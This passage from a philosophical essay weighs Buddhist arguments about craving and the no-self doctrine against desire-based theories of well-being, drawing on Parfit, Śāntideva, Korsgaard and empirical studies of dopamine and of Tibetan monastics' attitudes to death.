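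The cured leper judges that what he used to enjoy was never good, and Harris agrees. Harris interprets the leper's pleasure as itself a kind of suffering, rather than something good in itself that was outweighed by the infection. This is hard to accept, because although the embers would hurt a healthy man, they soothed the leper's itch, and he was the one who felt the result. Later Buddhists also disagreed about whether ordinary pleasures are really pleasures. The Vaibhāṣikas, an Abhidharma school whose case Vasubandhu reports, argued that they are.

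Without settling that dispute, the comparison supports a more modest conclusion, which is that wanting something and enjoying getting it doesn't show that a person is better off than he would be without the want. The leper wants the embers only because he is ill. He would be better off with neither the illness nor the embers, so his friends would do him little good by bringing more coal. The comparison fits gambling or the pursuit of fame better than it fits eating, since eating when hungry doesn't usually make someone hungrier.

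### Craving and wholesome desire

The Buddha also wanted things. He went out each morning to collect food, and he chose to teach. Harris therefore distinguishes two meanings of the English word "desire": craving, which is a grasping attachment to getting something, and simply being motivated to act. Even fully awakened people can have desires of the second kind. When such a motivation aims at something good, Buddhists call it wholesome desire (*kusala chanda*). *Better to Be a Renunciant* (Fink, 2013) gives the example of walking toward a destination without being attached to reaching it.

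Whether a desire is craving depends more on how a person wants something than on what she wants. Maya, who prefers the valley as farmland, may want it to keep feeding people. She campaigns for this, and if she loses the vote, she looks for another way to help. Or she may be unable to bear the thought of her family's fields changing, and lie awake hating Tom. She could also slide from the first attitude into the second, as parents do when they start out caring only about their child's good and then get angry because the child disobeys.

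Maya might accept the same gambles and give farmland the same 9 out of 10 in either state of mind. Harsanyi's utilities represent the order and strength of her preferences, but not whether they involve grasping. If Buddhists are right that grasping matters to how well her life goes, two people could have the same preferences, satisfied to the same degree, and still differ greatly in well-being.

The distinction between craving and other wants also lets Buddhists answer the charge that they want people to become inert. But it limits their argument to wants that involve craving, and they cannot tell how many wants do just by looking at what people choose.

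### The paradox of desire

In the early discourse *To Uṇṇābha the Brahman*, the Buddha's attendant Ānanda argues that people can use desire to abandon desire. When a Brahmin named Uṇṇābha asks him what the religious life is for, Ānanda says that its purpose is to abandon desire, and that the method includes concentration based on desire. Uṇṇābha objects that such a path would be endless, because nobody can abandon desire by means of desire. Ānanda asks Uṇṇābha whether he had a desire to come to the monastery that morning, and whether it ended when he arrived, and Uṇṇābha says that it did. In the same way, Ānanda says, a person's desire to become an arhat ends once she is one.

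Modern philosophers have had much the same argument. Webster's *The Philosophy of Desire in the Buddhist Pali Canon* describes an exchange begun by A. L. Herman, who thought that the paradox was real and that seeing this leads a person to let go of both the path and the goal. Wayne Alt answered, like Ānanda, that satisfying a desire eliminates it. If someone satisfies her desire to eliminate all her other desires, that desire disappears too. John Visvader objected that a person could get rid of her particular desires one by one and still have the "desiring mind" that produces them.

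Webster thinks all three had too simple an idea of desire. Buddhist authors recognize many kinds of wanting and do not condemn them all. If the path aims to end craving, a wholesome desire to end it is no more paradoxical than taking medicine in order to stop needing it. Herman's idea of letting go also raises his own question again, since letting go seems to require a desire to let go.

Ānanda does not rely on this distinction. In the Pali text on dhamma.gift, Uṇṇābha uses *chanda* for both the desire people should abandon and the desire by which they abandon it. Ānanda answers that a desire can end by reaching its goal. That is enough to remove the contradiction, but Visvader's worry is practical. Uṇṇābha's wish to reach the monastery ended at the gate, though he presumably still had other desires. Reaching a goal removes a single desire, whereas the path is supposed to remove the ignorance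 that produces cravings. People may well begin with a craving for peace of mind, and the training has to change that motivation.

### Counting wants

Suppose Tom's town gets built. In his first year there he wants ten things, all equally, and gets eight of them. By the next year the shop windows have made him want ten more things, and he gets sixteen of the twenty. The table also includes a person who wants nothing.

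| | Ten wants | Twenty wants | No wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants met | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Wants unmet | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Met minus unmet | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Share met | 80% | 80% | undefined |

Tom's satisfied and unsatisfied wants have both doubled, so the share that is satisfied is the same. Whether his life has improved depends on how welfare is measured. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a "Summative" desire theory, which adds up fulfilled desires and subtracts unfulfilled ones, with stronger desires counting for more. On that theory Tom is twice as well off. If only the share matters, he is no better off, and if only unsatisfied wants matter, he is worse off.

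Fink defends something close to the last answer. He treats desire, in the sense of craving, as a feeling that something is missing, and argues as follows:

1. If a person doesn't get what she craves, she would have been better off without the craving.
2. If she does get it, the feeling that something is missing goes away, which leaves her where she would have been without the craving.
3. So nobody is ever better off for having had a craving, even a satisfied one.

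Smokers satisfy far more cravings for cigarettes than non-smokers do. As Fink says, this does not make them better off, even leaving aside the damage to their health.

One objection is that a meal tastes better to someone who is hungry. Fink answers that people can enjoy food and music without craving them first. When part of the pleasure is relief, he thinks the earlier discomfort is at least as great. Someone who hears that her medical tests are clear feels relief only because she has spent days worrying. His claim is plausible in that case, but he gives no measurements to show that it holds generally. An hour of mild appetite before an excellent dinner may cause little discomfort and make the meal much more enjoyable.

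The philosopher David Benatar, whom Fink quotes, raises a different problem. If a good life were one without frustrated desires, people could turn a terrible life into a splendid one by giving up their desires or coming to want what they already have. Fink accepts that this might make them happy but denies that it would make their lives good. He imagines a man named Fred who never leaves home, sees nobody and plays solitaire all day, perfectly content. Most people would pity Fred, and if they are right to, the number of frustrated desires cannot be the whole measure of welfare either.

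### A craving made to order

Parfit objected to the Summative theory with the example of a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose each morning. In the example, he injects you with it and guarantees you a supply for life. You will always regret having become an addict, but the regret has a strength of 3 each day and the morning desire a strength of 10. The Summative theory subtracts the regret from the satisfied desire, so it implies that you gain 7 a day and that Parfit has benefited you.

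Parfit finds this implausible. He considers ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have, but rejects the idea because people in severe pain would also prefer not to have the desire for the pain to stop. If that desire did not count, severe pain could not be bad for them. He therefore settles on counting only "global" preferences, which concern a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole.

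Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, replies that Parfit's case may be impossible. He finds it hard to imagine wanting the injection very strongly, knowing that you are getting it, and still wanting it while you get it, all without any pleasure. If the injection is pleasant, the drug resembles a harmless food that a friend introduces you to and you then look forward to every day, like a morning coffee. He also points out that a standard psychology textbook defines addiction by the distress or harm it causes, so Parfit's healthy and well-supplied subject isn't really an addict.

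Heathwood accepts the consequences in a harder case of his own. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you now, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them. The new life would satisfy far more of your desires. Heathwood would refuse the offer, but he thinks he would be better off if he took it. A Buddhist can object to this reasoning without calling the new life bad. If creating wants and then satisfying them is a benefit in itself, then the shop windows benefited Tom, and the more he came to want, the better, as long as he kept getting what he wanted.

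### What the evidence can test

Experiments on rats and mice have examined whether an animal can want something strongly without getting much pleasure from it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of the brain involved in reward. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help. But when the experimenters put sugar solution in the rats' mouths, the rats still made the facial movements they make when they like a taste. Mice with a genetic change that gave them unusually high dopamine levels went after sweet food more eagerly than normal mice, but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

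These results make Parfit's drug less fanciful, because they suggest that something could greatly increase a want while adding little or no pleasure. They do not refute Heathwood, because the mice presumably still enjoyed the food somewhat, whereas Parfit's subject gets no pleasure from the injection.

The rat experiments give Buddhists mixed support. Buddhists say the arhat feels pleasure without craving, which is less mysterious if the brain produces liking and wanting in partly separate ways. But the rats are a poor model of an arhat, who still goes out each morning to collect food. The experiments also suggest that a change in brain chemistry can strengthen a want without any new belief about permanence or the self, which counts against the idea that every craving arises from a false belief. A Buddhist can reply that ignorance is a habit of perception that animals have too, but then it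 is hard to say what observation would show that a craving did not involve ignorance.

The Buddhist claim that satisfaction fades is easier to test. Psychologists call the process of getting used to good or bad changes hedonic adaptation. Fink cites evidence that people have a "set point" of happiness to which they eventually return. But if someone's set point is a happy one, returning to it is not bad for them. The set point also isn't fixed for everyone. In long-running surveys of German households, some people's satisfaction with life settled at a clearly different level over the years.

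Fink also makes the stronger claim that nothing people desire gives them lasting satisfaction once they have it. A long-term study could refute this by showing that people who got something they badly wanted were still more satisfied with their lives decades later than similar people who missed out. The object-related criticism would then be weaker, though still true of whatever people eventually lose.

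Such a study would not refute the subject-related criticism, because surveys rely on what people notice and are willing to report. On the Buddhist account, people mistake subtle suffering for pleasure, and the leper beside his embers might have rated his evening highly. But if reports of contentment can't count against the claim, reports of discontent are weak evidence for it. The Buddha appeals instead to the judgment of people who have lived both with craving and without it. Researchers could ask such people, but most who complete years of Buddhist training already believed in it when they started, and they have learned to describe their old pleasures in Buddhist terms.

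## If there is no self, whose preferences count?

Someone can accept everything Buddhists say about craving and still let Tom decide how to live. His wants may be foolish, and satisfying them may do him little good, but many people think he has the final say about his life because the wants are his. The no-self doctrine threatens this view, because if nothing owns Tom's wants, it is unclear how their being his could give them authority.

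### Suffering without an owner

The best-known Buddhist argument about ownership concerns pain. It comes from the eighth chapter of the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, Śāntideva's poem about becoming a bodhisattva. Śāntideva compares what we call "myself" to a line of ants or a marching army, which seems to be one thing but is only many things in a row or a group. If nobody is there to possess sorrow, he asks in the translation in Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.101*, "who can call sorrow his own?" Over three verses he argues roughly as follows:

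1. A series or a collection, such as a queue or an army, is not real in its own right.
2. A person is a series of moments and a collection of parts.
3. So, ultimately, no person exists to own any suffering.
4. If suffering has no owner, nobody has grounds for preventing only some of it.
5. Everyone agrees that there is reason to prevent suffering, at least in their own case.
6. So there is reason to prevent all suffering, whoever seems to have it.

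He adds that anyone who rejects the fifth step has no reason to prevent their own suffering either. In *The Śāntideva Passage*, Priest, Garfield and Jenkins (2014) point out that scholars read this part of the poem very differently, and they set out three reasonable interpretations.

Śāntideva does not mention preferences here, and applying his reasoning to them is a further step. The result is the ownership argument:

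1. People who give Tom's preferences final authority over his life do so because the preferences are his.
2. Preferences can have authority for that reason only if something apart from them owns them.
3. According to the no-self doctrine, nothing does.
4. So the fact that the preferences are Tom's does not give them final authority over his life.

People already want to prevent their own suffering, and Śāntideva argues that they have no good reason to stop there. The ownership argument only removes one reason for deferring to Tom and leaves the others intact. Even if no self owns Tom's wants, a planner can still treat them as evidence of what is good for him, as long as the two are reliably connected.

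One could follow Śāntideva more closely and say that, since no preference has an owner, all preferences deserve equal weight. This sounds like Harsanyi's sum, and it suggests that the no-self doctrine threatens Tom's final say over his own life more than his share in a social total. But Harsanyi gives equal weight to people, with one utility function for each. If the boundaries between people did not matter, only desires would be counted, and someone with many strong desires would count for more than someone who wants little.

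### Parfit's reductionism

Derek Parfit reached a similar view of persons in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to his reductionism, there is nothing more to a person than a brain, a body and a connected series of bodily and mental events. No further fact, such as a soul, makes Tom at seventy the same person as Tom at thirty.

*Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?* (Hidalgo, 2024) retells one of Parfit's thought experiments. Suppose a surgeon transplants each half of Tom's brain into a new body exactly like his, and two people wake up with his memories and character. They cannot both be Tom, because they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Yet this seems about as good for Tom as ordinary survival. Parfit concludes that psychological connections and the overlapping chains they form over a lifetime are what matter in survival, rather than identity. Such connections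 include remembering an earlier experience and carrying out an earlier intention.

*Personal Identity and Practical Reason* (Anomaly, 2008) sets out two conclusions that Parfit considered about people's concern for their own futures. The extreme claim is that, without a further fact, a person has no reason to be specially concerned about their own future. The moderate claim, which Parfit favoured, is that psychological connection can give a person such a reason, and that they may care less about times when they will be less connected to their present self. Parfit thought both claims were defensible.

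The extreme claim resembles the ownership argument, since both make ordinary concern depend on something that does not exist. The moderate claim makes ownership a matter of degree. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, had already argued that weak connections between earlier and later selves can loosen past commitments. Suppose Tom, at twenty-five, promises to give his savings to the town's football club when he is seventy-five. If by then he has few of the same memories, tastes and aims, the promise may bind him less. By the same reasoning, Tom's preferences at twenty-five have less authority over his life at seventy-five than over his next week. This matters for choices with effects that last for decades, such as the one about the valley.

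But weak connections do not give anyone else a better claim, since the old man may have little in common with the young one but probably has even less in common with Maya or a planner. Parfit's view is also less radical than the Buddhist one. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, he withdrew his earlier claim that one could fully describe reality without saying that people exist. He can therefore deny that Tom's wants have a separate owner and still say that Tom exists and that the wants are his.

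### Why not say the same about pain?

If preferences have no authority because there is no self to have them, suffering may be unimportant for the same reason. Buddhists cannot accept that, since their path aims to end suffering.

The scholar of Buddhism Paul Williams made a related criticism in *Altruism and Reality* (1998). As *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?* (Harris 2011) explains, Williams argues that selfishness requires only the ability to tell oneself apart from others. The everyday convention of persons lets Tom tell himself apart from Maya, so he can still put himself first. Williams concludes that Śāntideva's argument works only if persons do not exist even by convention. But then a bodhisattva could not tell who was in pain and so could not help anyone, which would destroy the path Śāntideva was recommending.

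Wetlesen (2002) reports in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?* that Williams concedes Śāntideva might have avoided this result by treating the conventional person as more than a label for impersonal events. Doing so would weaken the ownership argument, because such a person might own preferences too.

In *The Reality of Altruism*, Siderits (2000) answers that Śāntideva can accept conventional persons as long as he explains what the convention is for. Small children don't care much about tomorrow, so a child who is told "You'll be sorry tomorrow" has to learn to regard tomorrow's pain as her own. Siderits argues that this convention is justified because it reduces suffering, and that pain is bad whoever has it. So if people could reduce suffering further by caring about others as they care about their own futures, the reason for having the convention is also a reason to improve on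 it.

This gives Tom's preferences some authority, but only because letting him act on them will often prevent suffering, since he is usually well placed to look after himself. Where it doesn't, Siderits's account gives no reason to defer to him just because the preferences are his, though conventional persons may have rights on other grounds.

Williams also doubts that there could be a pain that nobody feels. Siderits replies that, conventionally, every pain belongs to someone, and that Śāntideva needs to deny this only at the level of ultimate truth. But he admits, in *Reply to Paul Williams*, that if pains ultimately must have subjects, the argument for altruism fails. He also does not think that reducing persons to impersonal events can succeed in the end, because of the Madhyamaka criticism that those events do not exist independently either.

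Harris grants that pains might exist without owners but still thinks Śāntideva's argument fails. Śāntideva relies on the common belief that people ought to prevent suffering. Most people also believe that they may give their own welfare some priority. Śāntideva uses the no-self doctrine to discredit the second belief, but it may discredit the first as well, since people formed both while assuming that suffering happens to lasting beings. Harris imagines a world in which suffering occurs only in flashes, with no connection to any other mental event, and has no intuition about whether anyone ought to prevent it.

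A Buddhist can reply that in our world pains belong to connected streams of experience. But if those connections matter, Tom has a reason to give priority to the stream he is part of. In what Harris calls Śāntideva's dilemma, stressing that persons are fictions gives people a reason for apathy, while stressing that they are real by convention gives them a reason to put themselves first. Harris concludes that the verses may be meditation instructions for people already committed to helping everyone. He later accepted, in *Demandingness, Well-Being and the Bodhisattva Path*, that philosophers should also take them seriously as an argument.

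Harris's objection is stronger against the duty to prevent suffering than against the claim that suffering is bad. He allows that a root canal without anaesthetic, or a moment of deep depression, may be bad in itself, which is enough to contrast suffering with preferences. If one of Harris's isolated flashes is a moment of agony, it seems better that it not occur, even if it is unclear whether anyone has a duty to prevent it. But if the flash is a moment of wanting a town in a valley, and somebody builds one there a thousand years later, it is hard to see how fulfilling the want has made anything better.

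The contrast between desires and pains depends on why pain is bad. Some marathon runners relish exhaustion that would make other people miserable, which suggests that a sensation is bad only when someone wants it to stop. If so, pain is bad because it frustrates a desire, and a Buddhist cannot dismiss ownerless desires while still counting ownerless pains. The ownership argument therefore needs the premise that some feelings are bad in themselves. Abhidharma philosophers cannot derive this premise just from the claim that feelings are ultimately real, because their lists of simple elements also include desire.

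### One person, three rankings

So far we have assumed that Tom's preferences form a single ranking, and that the only problem is who owns it. If a person is a collection of dispositions, there may be no single ranking to own. Suppose a third resident, Ruth, is undecided about the valley, and three of her dispositions matter to the choice. The options are the town (A), farmland (B) and the forest (C).

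| Disposition | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Love of company | A > B > C | A town has the most neighbours and a forest has none |
| Thrift | B > C > A | Farmland costs her nothing, planting trees costs a little and a town costs the most |
| Love of walking | C > A > B | A forest has the best paths, a town has pavements and farmland has fences |

Each ranking is consistent. But if Ruth settles each pair of options by a majority of her dispositions, the town beats farmland by two to one, farmland beats the forest by two to one, and the forest beats the town by two to one. Whatever she chooses, two of her three dispositions favor another option over it. If she compares the options one pair at a time and keeps the winner, the result depends on which pair she compares first. She ends up with the forest if she starts with the town and farmland, and with the town if she starts with farmland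 and the forest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes the same circle among voters. Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must follow the voters when they all agree, compare any two options only by how voters rank those two, and never let a single voter decide everything.

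Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied this theory of social choice to a single mind in "Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker", a chapter in Jon Elster's collection *The Multiple Self* (1986). Vienneau's *Faustian Agents* (2010) describes how Krause later developed the idea. An agent like Ruth has several rankings, and Krause calls her method of choosing among them her "character".

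Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each person already has a consistent utility function, and Ruth's dispositions do not supply one. She could get one by weighting each disposition by its strength. But Harsanyi measured strength by the gambles a person would accept, which does not give a separate measure of Ruth's thrift. To compare her thrift with her love of walking, she would have to judge how much each matters. She may be better at this than a stranger comparing Maya with Tom, but she would be forming a preference as much as discovering one.

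The example does not show how often this happens. If each of three dispositions were equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a circle, or one in eighteen. Real dispositions probably agree more than random ones. The circle shows only that, without an inner chooser who already has a ranking, something else has to settle the conflict. It does not prove that there is no self, since a person with a self could also have conflicting values.

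### Unity without a self

Christine Korsgaard thinks the need to act settles the question. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), she accepts Parfit's account of what persons are for the sake of argument, but denies that it decides how people should think of themselves when they act. She asks the reader to imagine that the two halves of someone's brain disagree and send the limbs contradictory orders. Neither half gets anything done until they agree. As Korsgaard puts it, "you have only one body with which to act," and Ruth likewise has only one vote.

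Acting also involves deliberating. Ruth looks for reasons to act on one of her dispositions rather than just waiting to see which is strongest. In doing so she identifies with some way of choosing, and Korsgaard regards this identification as the source of Ruth's unity. Since careers and friendships take years, identifying with plans for them also leads her to identify with her future self.

Parfit compared a person to a nation, which is nothing more than its citizens living together on its territory. Korsgaard instead compares a person to a state, which exists when citizens adopt a way of making decisions together. A state can have its own laws without any further entity behind its citizens.

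This is a good reply to the second premise of the ownership argument. A preference can be Ruth's because it fits the way of choosing she identifies with, even if nothing apart from her body and mind owns it. But Anomaly shows that Korsgaard proves less about whole lives than she thinks. A three-week project or a two-year friendship doesn't require someone to be the same agent from youth to old age, so Korsgaard's argument is compatible with Parfit's view that the connections can weaken over a lifetime.

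The authority Korsgaard defends also differs from preference sovereignty in two ways. It belongs to Ruth's considered decisions rather than her strongest wants, which fits Harsanyi's refusal to count the hand-washer's compulsion. It can also belong to groups. Korsgaard says that there are "agents of different sizes" and that people who share a territory need to form a state. Ruth, Maya and Tom share one valley, just as Ruth's dispositions share one body. The argument for treating Ruth as a single agent in her own life therefore supports treating the residents as a single agent when they decide about the valley. Her preference would then contribute to their decision without having final authority over it.

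### Does it matter that a want is mine?

Mark Johnston defends ordinary concern for oneself in a different way. He thinks personal identity matters in itself, and that psychological connections matter because they help to preserve it. As Hidalgo explains, Johnston takes Parfit to assume that if one fact consists in others, only those others can matter. Johnston replies that, on this assumption, nothing would matter if the world consisted of fundamental particles that did not matter in themselves. He thinks a painting can be valuable in itself even though the paint and canvas are not.

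Parfit responded by limiting his principle to cases like that of a copse, which is just another word for a small group of trees. Someone who knows that such a group stands on a hill learns nothing new from hearing that there is a copse there. Parfit thought that persons were related to their bodies and experiences in the same way, but not to particles, since knowing about someone's particles would not tell us everything about him. Johnston answered that we cannot establish reductionism just by examining our concepts. Parfit himself had said that strong evidence of reincarnation would support the opposite view. Hidalgo agrees that Parfit's response fails and prefers a Buddhist version of reductionism, in which persons are useful fictions and only the goodness or badness of feelings matters for its own sake.

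That version avoids Johnston's conclusion that nothing matters, because pains, unlike electrons, are bad. But this is a judgement about value, not something a Buddhist discovers by analysing a person into parts, and Johnston can make a different judgement about persons. Even if no part of Tom owns his wants, Johnston's painting example gives good reason not to conclude that it doesn't matter whose they are. The example does not show that Tom's ownership of his wants makes them decisive, because something can matter in itself and still matter less than other things.

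Johnston later raised a problem with dividing lives into stages. If there are shorter-lived beings very like persons, such as one that exists only while Tom is in his thirties, they seem to have interests too. If Tom saved for a pension in those years, he would be sacrificing someone who would never collect it. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, reports that Johnston calls such beings "personites" and denies that they exist, because if they did, they would have the same moral status as persons. Kowalczyk thinks a plausible ethics is possible even if they do have that status. Either way, anyone who counts preferences needs a reason to count those of whole people rather than those of each decade of their lives, and a useful convention would be reason enough.

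A few verses before the ones on ownerless suffering, Śāntideva asks: since everyone dislikes suffering equally, what is so special about me that I protect myself and not others? Setiya's criticism of a similar argument by Robert Wright applies here too. Setiya points out that an egoist need not think he is special, because he can hold that each person should pursue their own good. Similarly, someone who gives Tom's preferences authority over Tom's life can give Maya's preferences the same authority over hers. This doesn't require either of them to matter more than the other or to have an unchanging self.

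Setiya also says that his attachment to his wife and child does not depend on any theory of what "I" refers to. Much deference to other people does not depend on one either. Someone who respects a friend's wish to refuse an operation is usually thinking about whose body it is and who will live with the result, and those facts remain even if the friend is a person only by convention.

Setiya shows that this kind of authority is consistent, but a Buddhist can still ask whether it is a good idea. Susan Wolf argued against Parfit that people have practical reasons to care about persons, whatever persons turn out to be, because lives that include such care are better. In *Altruism in the charnel ground*, Harris (2018) thinks her argument probably succeeds against Parfit and applies to Śāntideva too. Harris finds a Buddhist reply in Śāntideva's claims about impermanence and the dissatisfactions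 of ordinary life. If those claims are true, a life organized around one's own wants is worse than Wolf supposes. But the reply depends on the argument about craving, because the no-self doctrine alone does not show that Tom should stop treating his own wants as special.

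## Would better-informed preferences escape the objection?

People who think preferences should decide have a natural reply to the argument from craving. If Tom wants something only because he is mistaken about it or about himself, they can count what he would want without the mistake. Informed-desire theorists already do this in the case of the town that floods. If craving depends on an illusion, as Buddhists say, correcting the illusion should deal with craving in the same way.

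It is harder to say what seeing clearly involves. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers revised the theory to deal with one problem after another:

1. Something is good for a person if she would want it with full information about it. But she may not understand the information, and she can learn some things, such as how a film will affect her, only by experience.
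2. Something is good for her if she would want it after experiencing every life open to her, with enough intelligence to understand them and no mistakes in reasoning about how to get what she wants. But a person like that may have very different needs. An uneducated labourer would not benefit from a hard mathematical problem just because he would enjoy it if he had studied mathematics.
3. Something is good for her if this fully informed version of her, thinking about her actual situation, would want her to want it.

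The philosopher Peter Railton proposed the third version in 1986. He treats the informed self as an adviser, so what an informed Tom wants for the actual Tom may differ from what he wants for himself.

### A Buddhist informed-desire theory

Harris thinks a Buddhist could accept an informed-desire theory, although he knew of nobody who had defended one. People organize their lives around many goals because they falsely suppose that reaching them will bring lasting satisfaction, so the theory would count only what someone would want if she deeply understood how such goals disappoint. It would also exclude desires that arise because people mistake passing things for lasting ones, as the woman does with the apple.

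Few ordinary wants meet both conditions. Harris thinks the list would probably contain only commitments to the Buddhist goals of becoming an arhat or a bodhisattva. The town would then be good for Tom only if it helped him towards one of these goals.

Suppose Ruth fully understands how frustrating a worldly career will be and still wants one, and her desire does not result from any cognitive error. Harris concedes in a note that a Buddhist who holds this theory must accept that getting the career would make her life go better. But Harris adds that such a Buddhist could deny that anyone like Ruth exists. Perhaps it is a psychological fact that everyone strongly wants to end dissatisfaction, and that nobody who understood what worldly pursuits involve would stay committed to them.

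The prediction that better-informed people would want to end dissatisfaction above all else may well be false. Someone can strongly want to end dissatisfaction and want something else more. Many parents know that their children will worry them, leave home and one day die, and they want children anyway. A Buddhist can answer that these parents don't understand this deeply enough. But if the only evidence that their understanding is shallow is that they still want children, nothing could count against the prediction.

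Framarin and Harris find support for the second condition in Dharmakīrti, an Indian Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. Dharmakīrti held that the Buddha acted from compassion, which differs from ordinary desire because it does not rest on false beliefs that things are lasting, pleasant or a self. A Buddhist theory could therefore count only motivations based on knowledge, either just those a person already has or also those she would have if fully informed.

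These two versions can give different results, though Framarin and Harris treat them as roughly equivalent. Suppose Tom has never thought about liberation. On the first version, reaching it would satisfy at most his general wish not to suffer. On the second, it might be the best thing for him, even though he has never wanted it. The second version therefore loses much of the appeal of desire theories. According to *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind such theories is that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own.

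### Desires that refer to a self

Hidalgo applies a similar filter to the desires that make people refuse Nozick's experience machine, such as the desire to be a certain sort of person. He argues that these desires depend on a false belief in an enduring "I" that acts and has qualities, and that desires that depend on false beliefs should not count in a theory of welfare. He compares them to wanting the angles of a triangle to add up to 200 degrees. Nobody can satisfy that desire inside or outside the machine, so it is no reason to stay out.

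An obvious objection is that Tom exists by convention and can be kind by convention. Hidalgo answers that conventional truths are useful fictions. Tom could also think of himself as kind inside the machine, but Nozick's point was that people want to be kind, not just to think they are.

This answer treats all conventional truths alike. The king in the *Questions of King Milinda* really came by chariot, and he would have been mistaken to say so if he had only dreamed the journey. Similarly, if Tom helps Maya repair her roof, her house is drier and she is relieved, but neither happens if he does it in the machine. A Buddhist can describe this difference without mentioning a self.

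The triangle comparison fits a desire that nothing could satisfy, such as the wish to remain the same unchanging self forever. Tom's desire to be kind is not like that unless he thinks only an unchanging self can be kind. If he stopped believing in a self, he might care less about being kind, but that would show that the belief helped cause the desire, not that the desire was for something impossible.

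If Hidalgo's filter removed every desire that refers to persons, it would also remove the bodhisattva's vow to free all beings. A Buddhist could restate the vow as a wish for suffering to end, whoever seems to have it. But Tom could also restate his desire, as a wish for this body and mind to produce kind acts. The filter is more convincing when it excludes only desires that cannot be restated this way, and most of what people want from a town or a farm can probably be restated.

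### Does denying the self change what people want?

If false belief in a self supports so many desires, people who reject the belief should want different things. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested a version of this idea in *Death and the Self*. They compared Tibetan monks and nuns from monasteries in India with lay Tibetans, Buddhists from Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Americans, most of them Christian or non-religious. They also asked 30 senior Tibetan scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist should.

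To check what people believed, the researchers first asked 520 participants, including 60 monastics, how similar they would be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). The Americans averaged 78.7 and the monastics 6.1. Every monastic answered 0 for five years ahead. The monastics also largely rejected the idea of a core self that stays the same throughout life. When given a list of reasons not to fear death, 95% of them ticked the statement that no self stays the same over time.

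Nearly 1,600 people, including 300 monastics, then answered a questionnaire on what frightened them about the thought of dying a year from now. Four of its 31 items concerned the annihilation of the self. The monastics feared this much more than other people did, though the researchers had expected them to fear it less.

In another task, 1,181 people, including 240 monastics, imagined having a disease that would kill them in six months. They could take a single dose of medicine that would give them six more months, or give it to a stranger with the same disease. The researchers varied how long the medicine would extend the stranger's life, from a month or less to more than five years. Most of the monastics said they would keep the medicine however long it would extend the stranger's life.

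| Group | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of the self's annihilation (1–7) | Would keep the medicine in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 2.99 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Christian Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Non-religious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31.2% |
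| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | 1.53 | 2.23 | not asked |

The monastics' total scores on the fear-of-death questionnaire were similar to those of most other groups, but they reported more of the one fear that the no-self doctrine should do most to relieve. They believed in an afterlife as much as the other religious groups did, so disbelief does not explain the result.

The medicine task is harder to interpret, partly because the choice was hypothetical. Nichols and colleagues also acknowledge that the monastics may have been more honest than other people, or may have thought they would do more good with the extra months than a random stranger.

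The researchers suspect that the monastics had accepted the doctrine without absorbing it. When people remember a past event, it still seems to have happened to them. Tibetan philosophers distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate sense of self that only prolonged meditation can dislodge. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators. All of them answered 0 for five years ahead, which also suggests they were giving the answer they had learned, since few people expect to lose every trait and value in that time.

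No direct replication seems to have appeared. An earlier paper from the same project, Garfield (2014), in *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience*, also reported that Buddhist culture often had significant effects, but not always the expected ones. *Death anxiety as mediator of relationship between renunciation of desire* is more encouraging for Buddhists. It concludes from two studies that giving up desire goes with less anxiety about death and better mental health. But giving up desire is different from believing that there is no self.

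*Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial of brief mindfulness exercises. Such trials cannot show whether years of meditation remove the innate sense of self. To find out, researchers would have to follow meditators for years and compare them with similar people who do not meditate.

Until someone does this, the monastics are the best evidence on whether information alone is enough. They knew the doctrine and could apply it to death, but most still preferred six more months of life for themselves to five more years for someone else. If their answers are sincere, a person can meet Harris's condition of "deeply" understanding only by going through training that changes what she feels as well as what she believes. An appeal to her informed desires is then an appeal to what she would want after that training.

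### Revealing desires or producing them

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a less demanding form of training, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. He wanted the reflection to be free of value judgements, so a therapist may not use praise or shame to remove a desire. Tom might picture his lungs and recall how stale his last cigarette tasted each time he reached for another. If he then stopped wanting cigarettes, Brandt would say his desire for them was irrational.

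Some meditation looks much like this. A meditator watches a craving arise, notices how it feels and sees it pass, and repeats this thousands of times. If nothing else happens, meditation plausibly meets Brandt's standard. But Buddhist training usually includes much more. Teachers compare pleasures to meatless bones, communities honour people who give them up, and some monks contemplate corpses in stages of decay.

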